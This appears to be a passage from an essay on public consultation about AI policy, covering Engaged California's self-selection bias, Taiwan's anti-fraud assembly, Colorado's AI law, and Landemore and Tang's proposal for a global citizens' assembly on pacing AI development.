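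Taken together, the polls show that national rules are popular but stopping states from acting is not. Even Republicans opposed the ten-year ban, by 50% to 31%. A legislator who wanted more detail could commission a poll that lets people choose federal rules only, state rules only, both or neither. She could also have experts from each side check the arguments presented to respondents, as the Program for Public Consultation did in its survey on AI regulation.

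Congress twice rejected preemption of state AI laws. Trump then signed an executive order telling his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework (Toscano and Stone, 2026). *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, also written for the Institute for Family Studies, treats the order as a way around public opposition. A supporter of the order could reply that 71% of respondents had asked for a national policy.

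### An open invitation in California

Engaged California is a state programme that lets residents discuss policy online. Its earlier pilots involved state employees and people affected by the Los Angeles fires. According to *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Governor of California, 2026), any resident could sign up from May, describe how AI affected their work, and suggest what the government should do. The questionnaire closed on July 2, and small groups then discussed the answers in live sessions.

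Engaged California's *What we heard* puts the total at over 2,700 people, roughly one adult in 11,000. In October the state published its report. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the strongest support:

- holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
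- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely

The main source of error is self-selection, since the people who sign up for a consultation on AI are likely to care about it more than most. Imagine that 20% of Californians are very worried about AI and are ten times as likely to sign up as everyone else. Their share of the participants would be:

(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 71%

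An official who read the comments would think that most Californians were very worried, when only a fifth were.

The live sessions couldn't correct this. The governor's office said the smaller group would be "reflective of the California workforce", but the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* describes a lottery among people who had already taken part and wanted to continue. In the invented example, a fair lottery would again produce a group in which about 71% were very worried. Route Fifty's *California's 'digital democracy' initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026) reports that the state also collected participants' age, gender, and race and ethnicity. Weighting by these traits would help only to the extent that they predict who worries about AI.

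The organisers of the Swiss assembly had the same problem with volunteers, but they knew how many people hadn't answered because they had started from a random list of addresses, which an open call doesn't have. Jeffery Marino, who directs the programme, told Government Technology that the insights depend on how well the state publicises the consultation. If a union or an environmental group publicised it better than the state did, its members would dominate the responses.

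Something like this might explain the second theme. The questionnaire for Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) was about work, yet none of the three themes is specifically about jobs. People worried about data centres may have used it to raise that concern. Or the language model the state used to categorise the comments may have grouped many complaints about layoffs under a demand for accountability. The first theme is better supported, because legal liability was also the most popular remedy in Anthropic's national poll, which didn't rely on people volunteering to discuss AI policy.

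The state could measure the effect of self-selection by putting the same questions to a sample built to resemble the population. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) survey on AI shows that this is practical. For it, YouGov matched and weighted 1,601 Californian adults by characteristics such as gender, age, race and education. They had joined a survey panel, but they hadn't come forward to talk about AI. If their answers on a theme differed widely from the consultation's, legislators would know to treat that theme with care.

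Supporters have already claimed more for the programme than its design allows. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2103* (2026), an analysis of a bill to make the programme permanent, quotes one group's promise of "more inclusive, representative, and deliberative processes" and records no arguments against the bill. The promise is fair as a comparison with public hearings, because far more people can answer questions at home than can spend a weekday in Sacramento. But the programme's results could still be a poor estimate of what Californians want.

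Governor Gavin Newsom said the state was "listening directly to people", and the recommendations are supposed to guide policy and add to his existing AI framework. But he had already chosen a direction in September, when he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans amid alarm over AI systems going rogue. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

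The resulting proposals, released in November, include independent oversight, enforceable safety standards, emergency powers to shut down dangerous models and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) traces them to the September order. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. The proposals fit the public's first theme well, but the order came almost a month before the public's report, so the match is not evidence that participants changed the policy.

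### Taiwan's fraud law and Colorado's AI law

Taiwan is the example advocates of deliberation cite most often. In March 2024, its digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and brought together about 450 of those who replied. They met online in small groups to discuss how to keep information trustworthy, at a time when fake celebrity endorsements were luring people into investment scams. Participants supported making platforms verify advertisers and take responsibility for fraudulent ads. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with both requirements.

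Four months is very fast for a new law, which suggests that the government was already working on one. Taiwan had put legal obligations on platforms that carry investment ads the year before, and few voters sympathise with scammers. The assembly may have strengthened the bill, or only made it easier to defend against the platforms' objections. Comparing the ministry's drafts from before and after the assembly would help show which.

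Colorado's legislators postponed their AI law in August 2025, two months before Stanford's participants discussed it, and narrowed it in 2026. This timing doesn't show whether any legislators considered the participants' views. If they did, they had an easy reason to set them aside, because too few Coloradans took part to give a precise result. A company lobbying against the law could fairly have said that nobody knew what informed Coloradans thought. Taiwan's ministry had asked for an answer to a question it was about to legislate on, while in Colorado a university brought the results to a legislature that was already rewriting its law.

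### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Some proposals go beyond any single government. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the development of the most advanced AI should be paced. Landemore and Tang argue that no company can safely slow down alone, and neither can the United States or China. They compare this to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can catch a hare alone.

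Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other country slows down, a country does better by slowing down when:

10 × p > 6, or p > 60%

Each country therefore needs good reason to trust the other. Landemore and Tang say that this trust requires verifying what the companies are doing and having a witness that all sides find credible. They don't think evaluators hired by the companies, who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can reassure a rival government. Their independent global assembly is meant to provide that reassurance.

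The argument depends on the payoffs. If a government believes that racing while its rival slows down would be worth 12, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and trust no longer helps. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that could ruin everyone isn't worth that much. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may think it is. An assembly would have to convince them of the danger, which is harder than reassuring them about each other. Citizens also can't see inside a data centre, so the verification would have to work first.

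Landemore's August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a global constitution for AI with the same kind of authority as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that flouted it would damage their reputations and might lose access to shared safety research or supplies of chips.

The declaration took decades to gain its influence, and according to the same essay, the world may not have even a few years. Cutting off chips would work faster, but the governments and companies that control the chips would have to do it, and the constitution is supposed to restrain them.

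To save time, Landemore would proceed in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from around the world deliberate online with one another, helped by AI facilitators, and improve or replace the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies feed into a global one that can ratify, amend or supersede what came before.

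She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users aren't a fair sample of humanity. She defends it by arguing that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. But that took a very long time, and women had to live under those constitutions until then. People who don't use chatbots also have different views from those who do. In Anthropic's poll, Americans who never use AI worried more about job loss than those who use it at work every day.

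The first stage would also put AI companies in charge of the opening questions and the summary, which fits badly with the independence called for in the September essay. Landemore herself cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey and found some of them more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. A draft written by such models could give the later stages a skewed starting point. She would have several models debate and record their disagreements, but this would not reveal a bias they all share.

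A better answer to the problem of speed may be for assemblies to work before and after a crisis. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Officials could then respond to a dangerous model in hours without waiting for an assembly to deliberate.

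The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to build from local discussions. In July 2026 it published recommendations for making citizens' deliberation part of the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It has since held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

Local groups can start without waiting for a world body. However, their results would be hard to combine if a group in Kampala and another in Lyon chose different questions and heard different experts. The communities would also be self-selected, because only those with an energetic organiser would be heard. Diplomats could still learn a lot from problems that kept coming up in very different places, provided nobody used the results to claim that a certain percentage of humanity shared a concern.

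### When officials are free to ignore the answer

Field experiments give the clearest evidence on whether better measurement changes what officials do. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a state spending proposal and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

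In a study published in 2021, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 US legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, and only 11% did. The ones who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

The two results are compatible. Legislators in New Mexico received one number about a bill they were about to vote on, while the dashboard offered general information that few had asked for. Someone who wants to influence an AI bill should probably deliver a short, local result just before the vote rather than a long national report on attitudes to AI, which is likely to go unread. But a misleading poll is also more dangerous if it arrives just before the vote.

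Citizens' recommendations have a mixed record of becoming policy. *Cherry-picking participation*, a 2018 paper by Joan Font and colleagues, followed 571 proposals from 39 participatory processes in Spain and found that costly proposals and those that challenged existing policy were less likely to be adopted. The danger is that officials can adopt the proposals they already liked and credit the public. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". Its members later rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

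Organisers tend to be more positive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which helps to develop Engaged California, wrote that the programme shows how public input "translates directly into coordinated action". The fire pilot produced 19 recommendations, but these are only requests. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes essays on online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore, which warn that such platforms can attract many people without giving them real influence.

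CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) describes a California law that makes Engaged California permanent from January 2027, if the legislature funds it. The law bars outside funders from choosing topics or taking part. It also makes the programme easier to check by requiring the state office that runs it to report each year how it found participants, what they recommended, whether the state carried out earlier recommendations, and whether doing so helped with the problem.

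This is a much better test than counting participants or publishing quotations, although the office will be evaluating its own programme. It also can't show whether a recommendation influenced a policy or only coincided with it. If Becerra signs an oversight law next year, the office could list "hold AI companies accountable" as a recommendation the state carried out, even though Newsom ordered the work before he had published what the public said.
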